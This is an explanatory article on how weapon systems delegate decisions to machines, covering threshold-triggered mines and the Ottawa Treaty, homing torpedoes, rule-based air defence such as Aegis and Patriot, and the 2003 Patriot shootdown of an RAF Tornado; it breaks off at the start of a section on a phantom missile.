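# Levels of automaticity in weapon systems: threshold, rule-based and goal-oriented decisions

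## What does it mean to delegate a weapon's decision to a machine?

Weapons have acted on their own, in limited ways, for more than a century. Armed forces now hand machines many of the steps in an attack, such as tracking a ship, steering a missile, choosing the moment to fire or picking the target. Some of these machines act when a single reading passes a set value. Others apply rules to several readings at once, and a few receive a goal and find their own way of reaching it. These differences affect how hard a task a machine can take over and how well the people who switch it on can foresee what it will do.

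Paul Scharre made this distinction in *Army of None* (2018), using the terms automatic, automated and autonomous. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, became a civilian policy analyst in the Pentagon. There he led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) profile *Paul Scharre*. The directive, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012, does not ban autonomous weapons. TIME reported that Scharre left the department in 2013 and has since worked at CNAS, a military-affairs think tank.

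Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, noted that there was no internationally agreed definition of an "autonomous weapon", and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still found no agreement on the term. The Pentagon's definition covers any weapon system that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, whatever kind of program it runs. Autonomy by itself is much broader. Scharre and Horowitz define it as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input, a definition that also covers airbags and anti-lock brakes.

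### Sensing, deciding and acting

A machine that performs a task on its own senses, decides and acts in a loop. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, 2016), a primer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes each step. Sensors collect data about the surroundings, and software interprets the data, often by comparing them with patterns in the computer's memory. A control system turns that interpretation into a course of action. Motors, wheels, wings or weapons then carry out the action, and in some machines sensors on these parts send data on the task's progress back to the control system.

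Military pilots know a similar cycle as the OODA loop, for "observe, orient, decide, act", a term coined by the US Air Force strategist John Boyd. A pilot who completes the cycle faster than an opponent changes the situation before the opponent has understood it. Much of the military appeal of automation comes from this speed advantage. Scharre quotes a 2009 Air Force plan for unmanned aircraft, which predicted that by 2047 technology would cut the time to complete the loop to micro- or nanoseconds.

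"Deciding" is a loose word for the middle step, which need not involve anything like deliberation. Whatever links what the machine senses to what it does counts as its decision programming, even if it is only a mechanical switch, as in the simplest devices. Boulanin points out that control systems do only what people have programmed them to do, however complex the programming. So a person who delegates a decision still makes one, but earlier and in more general terms. While a soldier with a rifle decides about the man in front of him, a designer who writes a targeting rule, or an officer who switches on a weapon that follows it, decides about every object that will fit the rule, including objects neither of them has imagined.

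A single object seldom carries out a weapon's whole loop. In Scharre's account, a weapon system has three parts: a sensor that searches for and detects targets, a decision-making element that decides whether to engage a particular target (use force against it), and a munition or other effector, such as a laser, that carries out the engagement. In his example of the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, the weapon system consists of the aircraft, its radar, the pilot and the missile. The radar finds the target, the pilot decides whether to attack it, and the missile attacks it. The parts can also be far apart, as when a patrol aircraft detects an enemy ship and passes the position to a friendly ship, which launches the missile.

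A homing munition, such as the AMRAAM missile, steers itself onto a target a person has already chosen. It senses the target, works out which way to turn, and turns, completing a small loop within a larger one in which the pilot has decided what to attack. The presence of a computer in a weapon therefore doesn't show that the choice of target has been delegated, since the computer may be deciding only the angle of a fin. A loitering munition, at the other extreme, can stay in the air over an area and search before it strikes. Some carry the sensor, decision element and warhead in one airframe, and Scharre counts such a munition as an entire weapon system by itself.

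### The search for a single scale

Engineers tried early on to measure delegation on a single scale. The most influential attempt was by Sheridan and Verplank (1978) in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report on the remote control of underwater vehicles. Robots could not yet do demanding undersea work alone, and the two engineers wanted to describe the range between full autonomy and manual control. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they proposed their levels of automation to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

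The original table ran to three pages, but most people know it in the condensed form that *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reprinted and then criticised. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it lists all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it acts on its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts first and must then tell the person. At level 8 it acts and tells the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it makes every decision and ignores the person.

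These levels describe what is left for the person to do, not how the program works, so they don't rank machines by intelligence. An armed landmine belongs at level 10, although its entire program may be a switch that closes under weight. Planning software that compares thousands of possible routes and recommends the best one belongs at level 4.

Johnson and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt the scale even as a ranking of human roles. The order of its levels is questionable, because whoever filters the options may have more power than whoever chooses from the remainder. This objection has some force for weapons. If a computer reduces two hundred radar contacts to three and an officer chooses among the three, the computer has already ruled out the other 197. A machine's level of autonomy also depends on how narrowly the task is defined. Some driverless cars in the Urban Challenge, a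 race run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, could follow a road but could not cope with traffic. Such a car is only partly autonomous at driving the course but fully autonomous at following an empty road. Johnson and colleagues concluded that autonomy is a relation between a machine and a task in a given situation.

Sheridan and Verplank limited their table, in its title, to "a single elemental decisive step", but later users applied it to entire missions. Sheridan remarked afterwards that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

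In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, urged the department to abandon "levels of autonomy" after reviewing many studies of them that the department had funded. It found that the armed services had spent significant time and money on competing definitions and had turned popular versions of Sheridan's scale into development plans. These plans assumed that a vehicle works at one level throughout a mission. But a mission consists of many functions, some of them running at once, and each can divide the work between person and computer differently, so a single aircraft may operate at several levels at the same moment. The levels also led designers to focus on the computer rather than its cooperation with the operator, which the task force blamed for brittle designs that needed extra staff to fill the gaps.

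These criticisms come from people concerned with buying and designing equipment. The task force thought the Pentagon was using too little autonomy, and one of its complaints about levels was that they encouraged fears of machines out of control. It assured commanders that people supervise all systems to some degree. That is true only if supervision includes writing the software and setting its limits beforehand, because with some weapons nobody can stop the attack. The argument against a single scale of levels still holds, since it is based on how missions work.

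### Three separate questions

Scharre (2015) argued in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* that people use the word "autonomy" for three different ideas: the type of decision the machine takes over, its relationship to a human controller, and its complexity. Because a single scale can mix these up, he separated them instead of adding another chart of levels. *Army of None* keeps the same division. A machine can count as "more autonomous" in any one of the three dimensions without changing in the other two.

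Scharre and Horowitz compared a mine with a toaster to show why the task matters. Both use very simple mechanical switches and run without human involvement once someone has set them going, but a toaster's error burns the bread, while a mine's kills somebody. They also divided the use of force into smaller tasks, including acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, aiming, selecting which target to engage, timing the shot, homing in and detonating. A machine can do several of these while a person does the rest. Boulanin built his study around the task being automated because he considered it imprecise, if not meaningless, to call a system autonomous without naming the function. Few diplomats worry about automating navigation and take-off, but many worry about automating the functions that find and attack targets.

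Then there is the relationship between the person and the machine while the task is under way, for which Scharre uses three phrases that have become standard:

- With a person **in the loop**, the machine senses and may recommend, but it waits for approval before it acts. Scharre calls such operation semiautonomous.
- With a person **on the loop**, the machine goes through the entire cycle by itself while someone watches and can stop it. This is supervised autonomous operation.
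- With the person **out of the loop**, the machine carries out the task after activation and nobody can intervene. This is fully autonomous operation.

The same machine can move between these arrangements. A robot vacuum cleaner runs under supervision while its owner is at home and without it once the owner goes out, though nothing in its program has changed. (Scharre's used to shut itself in the bathroom.)

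Scharre opens the book with a Cold War case that shows what a person in the loop can add. In September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported, at its highest level of confidence, that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought five missiles were oddly few for a real attack, so he asked the ground radar operators whether they saw anything. They did not, and he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm. The Soviet Union had delegated the sensing to a machine but left the judgement to people, which worked because Petrov had some minutes to spare and a second source to consult. A person on the loop often has neither. Armed forces let defensive guns and missiles fire on their own because salvos of incoming missiles can overwhelm human operators, so supervision is weakest in the situations that most justify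 delegation.

The third dimension, the sophistication of the machine's decisions, concerns only the program. The three dimensions are logically independent, so a weapon's position on one does not determine its position on the others. The mine is a very crude device, yet nobody can call it off, while a very elaborate program may only advise a person. In practice, the dimensions influence one another. Scharre observes that more sophisticated machines can take on more complex tasks in harder surroundings, and an engineer who wants to remove the person from a complicated task will usually need a better program.

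### Two thermostats and a car

Scharre explains the third dimension using the example of an old mechanical thermostat, which senses only the room's temperature. The user sets the desired temperature, and the device turns on the heating when the room gets too cold or the air conditioning when it gets too warm. Sensing leads directly to action, and anyone who can read a thermometer can predict what the device will do. Scharre calls such a system automatic. A plainer name is threshold control, because the program acts when one measured quantity passes a set value.

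A programmable thermostat also takes account of the day and time. Suppose the owner has set it to 20 degrees on weekday mornings and 15 degrees while everyone is at work. A reading of 17 degrees turns the heating on at seven on a Tuesday but leaves it off at noon. Because the temperature alone no longer determines what the thermostat does, a guest who doesn't know the schedule may think it is broken. Someone who knows the schedule can still predict every action. Scharre calls this kind of system automated. It is a rule-based program, which combines several inputs using rules that its designers or users wrote beforehand.

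A goal-oriented system, which Scharre calls autonomous, receives an objective and chooses its own actions to reach it. For example, a passenger gives a self-driving car a destination, and the car decides when to stop, go and change lanes.

The three categories are not sharply separated. In 2015 Scharre classed self-driving cars as automated and kept "autonomous" for machines that learn or behave in ways nobody could predict from their code, such as a thermostat that learns its owner's habits. By 2018 he was using self-driving cars as his standard example of an autonomous system. He admits that the line is blurry and observes that people tend to call a machine autonomous before it exists and automated once they have it. Boulanin also found that experts disagreed about whether an autonomous system is a separate kind of system or just a more complex automated one.

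One problem is that the labels describe both how the program gets from sensing to action and how well the user understands it. Users can learn more about a machine while the machine stays the same, so how the program works is a more stable basis for sorting. We can then examine what the user can predict about each kind. The table shows how each kind works and what its user can predict, following Scharre's descriptions in *Army of None*.

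| Decision programming | Inputs | Who fixes the response | What the user can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold control ("automatic") | One measured quantity | The designer builds in the response; the designer or user sets the value that triggers it | Each action, from the reading alone |
| Rule-based program ("automated") | Several variables, such as temperature, day and hour | Designers and users, through rules and settings they write in advance | Each action, given training and knowledge of the inputs and settings |
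| Goal-oriented system ("autonomous") | A goal, and many variables that describe the situation | People set the goal and the limits; the system chooses the actions | The task it will attempt, but not necessarily each action |

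## How does a weapon decide with a single threshold?

Threshold control, which old thermostats also use, needs only one instruction: act if the reading *x* is at least the set value *t*. In a landmine, *x* may be the weight on a switch, and in a naval mine, it may be the noise of a passing ship. The program contains no map and no description of a target. Far more complex software can end with the same comparison, for example when a system acts once a trained recogniser's confidence score reaches a set value.

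A commander who lays a mine wants to stop soldiers or vehicles and uses weight as a sign of them, but the sign can mislead. The device may act when the object is not a proper target (a false alarm) or fail to act when it is (a miss). Whoever sets the threshold *t* decides how many errors of each kind to accept.

### What the setting does

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a sensor measures some quantity in everyone who walks past. Readings from proper targets follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 2, and readings from everyone else follow one with a mean of 0. Both have a standard deviation of 1, so the curves overlap considerably. If a thousand people each walk past a separate device, and one in 20 is a proper target, then 50 are proper targets and 950 are not.

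With *t* at 1, the threshold is one standard deviation below the targets' mean and one above everyone else's, so 84% of targets and 16% of the others exceed it. Because there are 950 others, the devices go off against 151 of them, compared with 42 targets, and only about 22% of the activations are against proper targets. The table gives the results for four settings.

| Threshold *t* | Targets caught (of 50) | Targets missed | False alarms (of 950 others) | Share of activations against targets |
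|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 1 | 475 | 9% |
| 1 | 42 | 8 | 151 | 22% |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 22 | 54% |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 1 | 86% |

At *t* = 2, slightly more than half the activations are against targets, but half the targets pass unharmed. At *t* = 3, most activations are against targets, but most targets escape. Changing the threshold never reduces both kinds of error at once. Reducing both requires a measurement that puts the two curves further apart. If the targets' mean were 4 instead of 2, a weapon with a threshold of 3 would activate against 84% of them, and 97% of its activations would be against targets.

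The best threshold depends on how bad each error is, so choosing one involves judging what a bystander's life is worth. At a reading of *x*, the curve for targets is e^(2*x* − 2) times as high as the curve for other people, but there are 19 other people for every target. A target and a non-target are therefore equally likely when e^(2*x* − 2) = 19, at a reading of about 2.5. A designer who thinks a false alarm is exactly as bad as a miss should put the threshold there. If they think a false alarm is ten times as bad, they should put it at about 3.6, where the device detects only 5% of targets. If they think a miss is ten times as bad, they should put it at about 1.3, where the device detects 75% of targets but seven in ten activations are false alarms.

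The share of correct activations also depends on who happens to be there. If *p* is the proportion of proper targets among passers-by, *H* the fraction of targets that exceed the threshold and *F* the fraction of others that do, then

share = *pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

With *t* at 1 and one proper target in every 20 people, proper targets cause 22% of activations. On a closed strip of ground in front of an attacking army, 19 people in 20 might be proper targets, and the share would rise to 99% at the same setting. Once the army has left, *p* is zero and every activation is a false alarm. The mechanism is fully predictable in all three cases, but its results can still be indiscriminate because knowing how it responds to a reading is not enough to predict who will produce that reading.

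### Mines as decision devices

A mine comes close to deciding with a single threshold. According to Scharre, mines do not search for targets, and they stay where someone put them, except for some naval mines that drift with the current. People disagree about whether mines count as autonomous weapons, but their programs are well understood.

For an anti-personnel mine, the two curves in the example almost coincide, because weight can distinguish a person from a hare but hardly a soldier from a farmer. When the curves coincide, *H* equals *F* and the formula reduces to *p*. The share of explosions under soldiers is then the share of soldiers among the people who walk there, whatever the threshold. A mine meant for vehicles can have a much higher threshold, which spares most people on foot, but a tank and a loaded civilian lorry may both exceed it. Designers can use the threshold to choose which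 class of object sets off the mine, but not which side the object belongs to.

Some naval and anti-tank mines also have a counter, which lets the first few targets pass so that the mine explodes against a ship or vehicle later in the convoy. One safe passage therefore doesn't prove that a route is clear. Whether the mine explodes depends on the count as well as the present sensor reading, so an observer who hasn't kept count cannot predict which vehicle it will destroy. The counter doesn't distinguish between types of vehicle, so a mine set to three will explode under the third vehicle even if it is an ambulance.

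A mine can also remain live for years after a war has ended, unless its designers have made it deactivate itself. Even a cautious threshold gives poor protection over such a period. In the invented example, a device set at 2 goes off against only 2.3% of people who are not targets. But if a hundred such people walk past the device one after another, the chance that one of them sets it off is about 90%.

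Self-deactivation adds a timer, so the mine detonates only if the sensor reading is high enough and the time has not run out. If the timer works, it greatly reduces the number of civilians who can come across a live mine, but it does not make the mine any better at distinguishing among the people who come across it while it is live.

### The humanitarian record

By the mid-1990s, according to an estimate that Scharre cites, more than 110 million landmines lay in 68 countries. Most of the people they have harmed since have been civilians, as the formula would lead us to expect. The 2026 edition of *Landmine Monitor*, an annual survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, recorded 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, a five-year high. Civilians made up some 84% of them, as ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reported, and half were children.

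Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents use mines widely, had 1,891 of the casualties, more than any other country for the third year in a row. Syria had 1,602, a rise of more than 50%. The increase came after the main war, when large numbers of civilians went home following the fall of the Assad government at the end of 2024. Many more civilians were then walking over the same devices in the ground.

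These totals overstate the casualties from mines alone, because the count in Landmine Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026) also includes casualties from cluster munition remnants and other explosive remnants of war. A mine that explodes when a child steps on it has worked as designed, unlike an unexploded shell that injures a child who picks it up.

Mine clearance is slow. Deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, according to the demining charity Mines Advisory Group's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). Almost a quarter of Ukraine may be contaminated by mines and unexploded ordnance, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

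### The Ottawa Treaty and the states that left it

Governments first tried to restrict mines through the United Nations talks on conventional weapons, but every state had to agree, and the heaviest users of mines refused. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed those talks by inviting governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months and sign a complete ban. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty, which entered into force in March 1999. Its members may never use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten, and they cannot join with reservations.

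The ban covers mines that the victim sets off, including those with a timer that later disables them, but leaves anti-tank and naval mines legal. The United States, which never joined, considers the timer more important. In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded a restrictive 2022 policy and allowed combatant commanders to decide where and when to use "non-persistent" mines (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*).

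The treaty had large effects for a generation. According to Global Rift, 94 countries have destroyed all their stockpiled mines, more than 55 million in total. Thirty-two members have cleared every known minefield on their territory, most recently Croatia in March 2026. The number of states with contaminated land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

Then five members near Russia decided to leave. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania filed their withdrawals on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). A withdrawal takes effect after six months, so the Baltic states were out by the end of December, Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Lebanon joined in the meantime, and the treaty had 162 members in November 2026.

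Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a state at war when its six-month notice period ends remains bound by the treaty until the war is over. In July 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The other members rejected this in December, declaring that the treaty does not allow suspension. *Landmine Monitor* found that Ukraine and Russia, which never joined the treaty, had both been using anti-personnel mines.

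In its notice to the other treaty members, the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), the Polish government argued that staying in the treaty put it at "a grave disadvantage" because a hostile state could exploit Poland's legal and moral restraint. It promised to keep limiting harm to civilians. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), attributes the return of mines in Finland mainly to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics after the experience of Ukraine.

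Shortly before Poland left the Ottawa Convention, its prime minister, Donald Tusk, said the country would be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours if a threat emerged (Reuters, *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit*, 2026). Finland plans to acquire one million mines, according to *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence.

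Much of the disagreement is about *p* in the formula and how long it stays high. If an army lays mines only when an invasion is imminent, on ground that civilians have left, most of the people who step on them may well be enemy soldiers, and a crude threshold is good enough. Tusk's 48-hour plan fits this reasoning. Opponents at the treaty's meeting in December 2025 denied that any military use could outweigh the human harm, and Landmine Monitor (2025) warned that clearing mined land can take decades. Over that time *p* falls towards zero, so the defenders' case is strongest for the weeks of an invasion and weakens with every year that the mines stay in the ground. Marking, mapping and removing the mines would matter more to civilians than any adjustment of the threshold.

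### Torpedoes that homed on sound

German submarines of the Second World War faced a similar problem, because a homing torpedo could steer towards the submarine that had fired it. Ordinary torpedoes ran in a straight line and often missed. In 1943 Germany introduced the Falke ("Falcon"), which listened for merchant ships, steered towards their noise and exploded when it reached them. Only three submarines used it in combat before Germany replaced it with a faster version, the Zaunkönig ("Wren"), which could also catch the quicker warships that escorted convoys.

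A seeker of this kind responds to any propeller it can detect, and the nearest propeller at launch belongs to the submarine. The Falke therefore travelled 400 metres before its seeker switched on. This added a second condition, so the torpedo homed on a sound only if the sound was strong enough to detect and the torpedo had already run 400 metres. The delay keeps the seeker off while the noise is most likely to come from the wrong ship, but it doesn't help identify what is making the noise. Some later missiles use the same idea. The Harpoon, an American anti-ship missile, has a mode in which it flies past other ships and turns on its seeker only at a designated location.

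Scharre writes that two U-boats, U-972 in December 1943 and U-377 in January 1944, sank when their own torpedoes circled back and hit them, and that Germany introduced the 400-metre limit in response. The evidence for this cause is weak in both cases. U-972 disappeared with its entire crew after a last radio message in December 1943, and War History Online's *Did This U-boat Sink Itself With One of Its Own Torpedoes?* calls its exact fate a mystery.

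Most post-war historians accepted that U-377 was sunk by one of its own torpedoes, largely because U-boat Command had received at least two garbled emergency messages at about that time. More recent research, including work by the naval historian Axel Niestlé, suggests that the British warships *Wanderer* and *Glenarm* probably sank it with depth charges on 17 January 1944. Historians had previously credited those ships with sinking a different submarine, U-305. The cause of U-305's loss is now unknown, but it was possibly sunk by its own torpedo.

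The order of events is also doubtful. U-boat Command's daily record, the *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log*, still listed U-377 and U-972 as at sea on 22 January 1944, so the command could hardly have changed its torpedoes by then because of their loss. In Scharre's own description, the earlier Falke already ran 400 metres before its acoustic sensor switched on. The limit therefore looks more like a precaution in the original design than a response to these two sinkings.

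The distance condition protected a submarine only during the first 400 metres of the torpedo's run, since a torpedo that turned around later could still detect the submarine's noise. Crews therefore dived immediately after firing and went completely silent so that the torpedo would have no noise from them to detect. This also made it hard for them to know what the torpedo had hit, if anything. On 19 January 1944 the war log recorded that U-390 had fired a Wren while submerged and heard a muffled explosion after 92 seconds. The command suspected a faulty detonator but thought the boat had evidently scored a hit, and it put off a final explanation until the commander returned.

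The Allies exploited the same simplicity by towing a noisemaker called the Foxer behind their ships. A Wren's seeker would work as designed and steer towards the loudest sound, but that sound now came from the decoy, and the torpedo would explode harmlessly against it. However, the Foxer's noise also gave away the convoy's position to other U-boats. German engineers responded with an improved seeker, but Germany surrendered before they had finished testing it.

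## How does a weapon decide by rules over many variables?

The Falke torpedo checked only the strength of a sound and the distance it had run before it homed on a ship. An air defence system must check more variables, because no single measurement separates an incoming missile from a returning friendly aircraft. Both may be fast, losing height and flying straight at the radar. Air defences still shoot down friendly aircraft, as Kuwaiti units did with three American F-15E fighters in March 2026, early in the Iran war, according to Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026).

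### From an echo to permission to fire

A radar picks up the same object many times, and a computer joins the detections into a track, which records the object's position, height, speed and heading. The system then must determine what the object is and whose it is.

An object's flight path helps to identify it. A ballistic missile follows an arc, which Scharre points out is hard to confuse on radar with the path of an aircraft in level flight. Anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals, are harder to recognise because they descend towards the radar much as an aircraft descends towards a runway.

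To find out whether an aircraft is friendly, the system sends a coded radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft returns a coded reply. Armed forces call this identification friend or foe, or IFF. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, since a friendly aircraft's equipment may be broken or lack the right codes. Besides "friend" and "hostile", the American Patriot system has intermediate classes such as "assumed friend" and "unknown".

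The target's class and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that set out when a crew may use force, then determine what the weapon may do. A commander may allow automatic fire at ballistic missiles, which leave little time for discussion, but require a person's approval before firing at anything that might be an aircraft.

### One track through a decision table

The rules in this table are for an invented missile battery. Its computer goes down the rows and applies the first one that fits.

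| IFF reply | Speed | Height | Heading | Class | What the battery may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Any | Any | Any | Friend | Hold fire |
| None | Over 1,000 m/s | Follows a ballistic arc | Towards the defended area | Ballistic missile | Fire automatically unless the crew stop it |
| None | 200 to 1,000 m/s | Falling | Within 10° of the radar | Anti-radiation missile | Fire if the crew approve |
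| Any other case | Any | Any | Any | Unknown | Track it and ask headquarters |

Suppose a tracked object is moving at 250 metres per second and descending through 5,500 metres, on a course 4 degrees off the radar. The battery sends its IFF signal and gets no reply. The object is too slow for the ballistic missile rule but meets every condition for an anti-radiation missile, so the crew may shoot it down.

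If the object instead answers correctly, the first row applies and the battery holds its fire, even though the speed, height and heading are unchanged. If a silent object turns slightly, to 11 degrees off the radar instead of 4, it is merely unknown, and the crew must ask before acting.

Each condition works like the threshold in a mine, and requiring several at once makes a rule narrower. Suppose all friendly jets fly within the rule's speed limits, 30% lose height near the battery, 10% head for its radar and 2% fail to reply. If these conditions were independent, six in every 10,000 friendly flights would meet all four (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0006).

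But the conditions may be far from independent. If the battery stands beside an airfield, practically every returning aircraft descends towards it, so the conditions on height and heading no longer exclude any of them. All 200 silent aircraft in every 10,000 then fit the rule. The rule still has the same number of conditions, but only the IFF reply protects a friendly pilot.

### Rules written by a ship's crew

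The crew chooses many of these conditions in Aegis, a system that connects a warship's radar with its weapons. The US Navy first fielded Aegis in 1983, and by 2018 it was on more than eighty ships. Scharre visited the centre in Virginia where the Navy trains Aegis operators, when Captain Pete Galluch commanded it.

A computer called Command and Decision controls the radar and weapons according to "doctrine statements", which are rules about particular kinds of threat. Months before a deployment, a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors studies the mission, the region and the likely enemy weapons, then drafts these statements for the captain's approval. A destroyer that would face Iranian missiles in the Persian Gulf may therefore carry different rules from one that would face Chinese missiles in the western Pacific. Only the captain may activate the statements, unless the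 captain has delegated this power in writing to the tactical action officer, who directs the fighting from the ship's combat information centre.

Aegis has four settings for using its weapons:

- In manual, people direct each engagement themselves.
- In Semi-Auto, the computer does part of the work of preparing a shot, and a person decides whether to fire.
- In Auto SM, the computer does more of the preparation, but a person must still act before a missile leaves.
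- In Auto-Special, the ship fires at any track that meets the conditions unless somebody intervenes.

A person stays in the loop in every setting except Auto-Special, where the crew is on the loop. The crew can apply different settings to different threats at the same time, such as Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles.

In a simulated engagement, Galluch's team launched a missile manually in under a minute. Semi-Auto cut that time by more than half, and Auto-Special took only a few seconds. Galluch thought manual control was good enough against one or two missiles, but the watch has only ten or twelve people, who may also be directing fighters and fighting off small boats. The crew group their statements so that one button can activate the whole set in an attack that would overwhelm them.

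A hardware switch limits what any of these rules can do. Unless an officer inserts a key and turns it to green, no voltage reaches the weapons and nothing can fire. When the crew arrive in a region, they leave the key at red, activate their rules and watch whether ordinary traffic would have triggered a shot. This tests the rules against real airliners and fishing boats without putting them at risk. Even in the Auto-Special demonstration, the key stayed at red until Galluch gave the order, and the officer turned it back as soon as the missile launched. The team then fired another simulated missile and destroyed it in flight to show that they could still abort after launch.

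Galluch had spent months at a time in the Gulf with a tested set of doctrine ready but none of it active. The Navy thus relies on writing rules for a specific mission and keeping them switched off for most of it.

### Where rules run out

Even a careful crew cannot consider every combination of readings. If a program uses six variables, such as speed, height, rate of descent, heading, distance and IFF reply, and divides each into four bands, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible cases. With ten variables there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. At one minute per case, an officer would need about 68 hours to consider the smaller set and about two years of nonstop work to consider the larger one.

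Knowledge of the mission reduces the number of cases. If intelligence about the enemy lets the crew drop one band from each of the six variables, 3⁶ = 729 cases remain. Rule-writers also save work by leaving variables out of a rule. A rule that uses only two of the six variables covers 4⁴ = 256 cases, including many that its author never considered.

Some cases may fall under no rule, so the program needs a default. In the invented table, the default is the last row, under which the crew tracks the object and asks headquarters. This would apply to an attack drone flying at 50 metres per second, because every rule for firing requires a higher speed, and the drone might arrive before headquarters answers. A gap in the rules can lead to a missed threat if the default is to hold fire, or to a false alarm if the default is to fire.

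Rules can also contradict each other. One rule might forbid fire at anything with a correct IFF reply, while another orders automatic fire at anything fast, low, close and heading for the ship. The first covers 1,024 of the 4,096 cases and the second covers 16. They overlap in only four, but one of these could be a damaged friendly jet trying to reach its carrier. The designers have to decide which rule prevails, because following the ban could let through an enemy who has copied the code, while following the order would mean shooting down the jet. Forty rules form 780 pairs that might conflict, which is why Galluch's crews tested how their doctrine statements overlapped.

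More checking can, in principle, find gaps and contradictions in the rules, but not cases that depend on a variable nobody included. A table may cover every combination of speed, height and heading but omit the case where there is no object in the sky to measure. In 2003, for example, a Patriot unit fired at a missile that did not exist.

### The loss of the Tornado

Patriot is a ground-based system, and each battery has a radar, a control station and up to eight launchers. During the invasion of Iraq, its task was to protect troops from ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles (Defense Science Board, 2005).

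Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile hit the second aircraft, ZG710, at about 5,500 metres, just after the pilot began the descent. It killed both men aboard, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and Dave Williams.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarised the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. Patriot recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF (identification friend or foe) reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because designers had based them on the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met all of these criteria once it began to descend, because its flight profile matched and it gave no IFF reply.

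The crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They interrogated the track and got no answer. The officer in charge, according to Scharre, was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training. She asked other Patriot units by radio whether they could see the missile. None could, but their radars may not have been in a position to. She gave the order to fire.

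Scharre writes that the crew had only seconds, but the board put the time at about one minute. The difference matters because the board also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Identification failed at both the battery and the aircraft. Coalition aircraft used encrypted (Mode 4) and unencrypted (Mode 1) IFF. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, and a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any interrogation during the mission. It considered a power failure the most likely cause. Some failures of this kind gave no warning in the cockpit, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF. Scharre suggests that the crew may have switched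 it off over Iraq and forgotten to switch it back on, but the board ruled this out.

The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. These limits may have made the codes hard to get. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but loading them would have made no difference if the power failure had also disabled Mode 1.

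The Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights for its return. These procedures did not account for where the Patriot batteries were, and the board thought planners might have chosen another route if they had considered this. As in the example of the battery beside an airfield, an ordinary approach to land met the rule's flight-path conditions, and only a working IFF set could have stopped the system from classifying the aircraft as a threat.

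The board concluded that the classification criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq, and that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft after a wrong classification. It also listed as contributing factors Patriot firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, IFF on both sides, the routes and the misleading instructions to aircrew. Caplin (2004), the minister who reported this to Parliament, stressed that there was no single cause. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found that the crew had followed procedures in "perceived self-defense" and attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF failure. That explanation leaves out the classification criteria, which were so broad that the IFF failure became a reason to fire.

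### The missile that was not there

After the loss of the Tornado, the Army ordered Patriot crews to approve every shot at an anti-radiation missile. Units also kept their launchers on standby, so the system could track targets but not fire until somebody made the launchers ready. The system remained in automatic mode for ballistic missiles.

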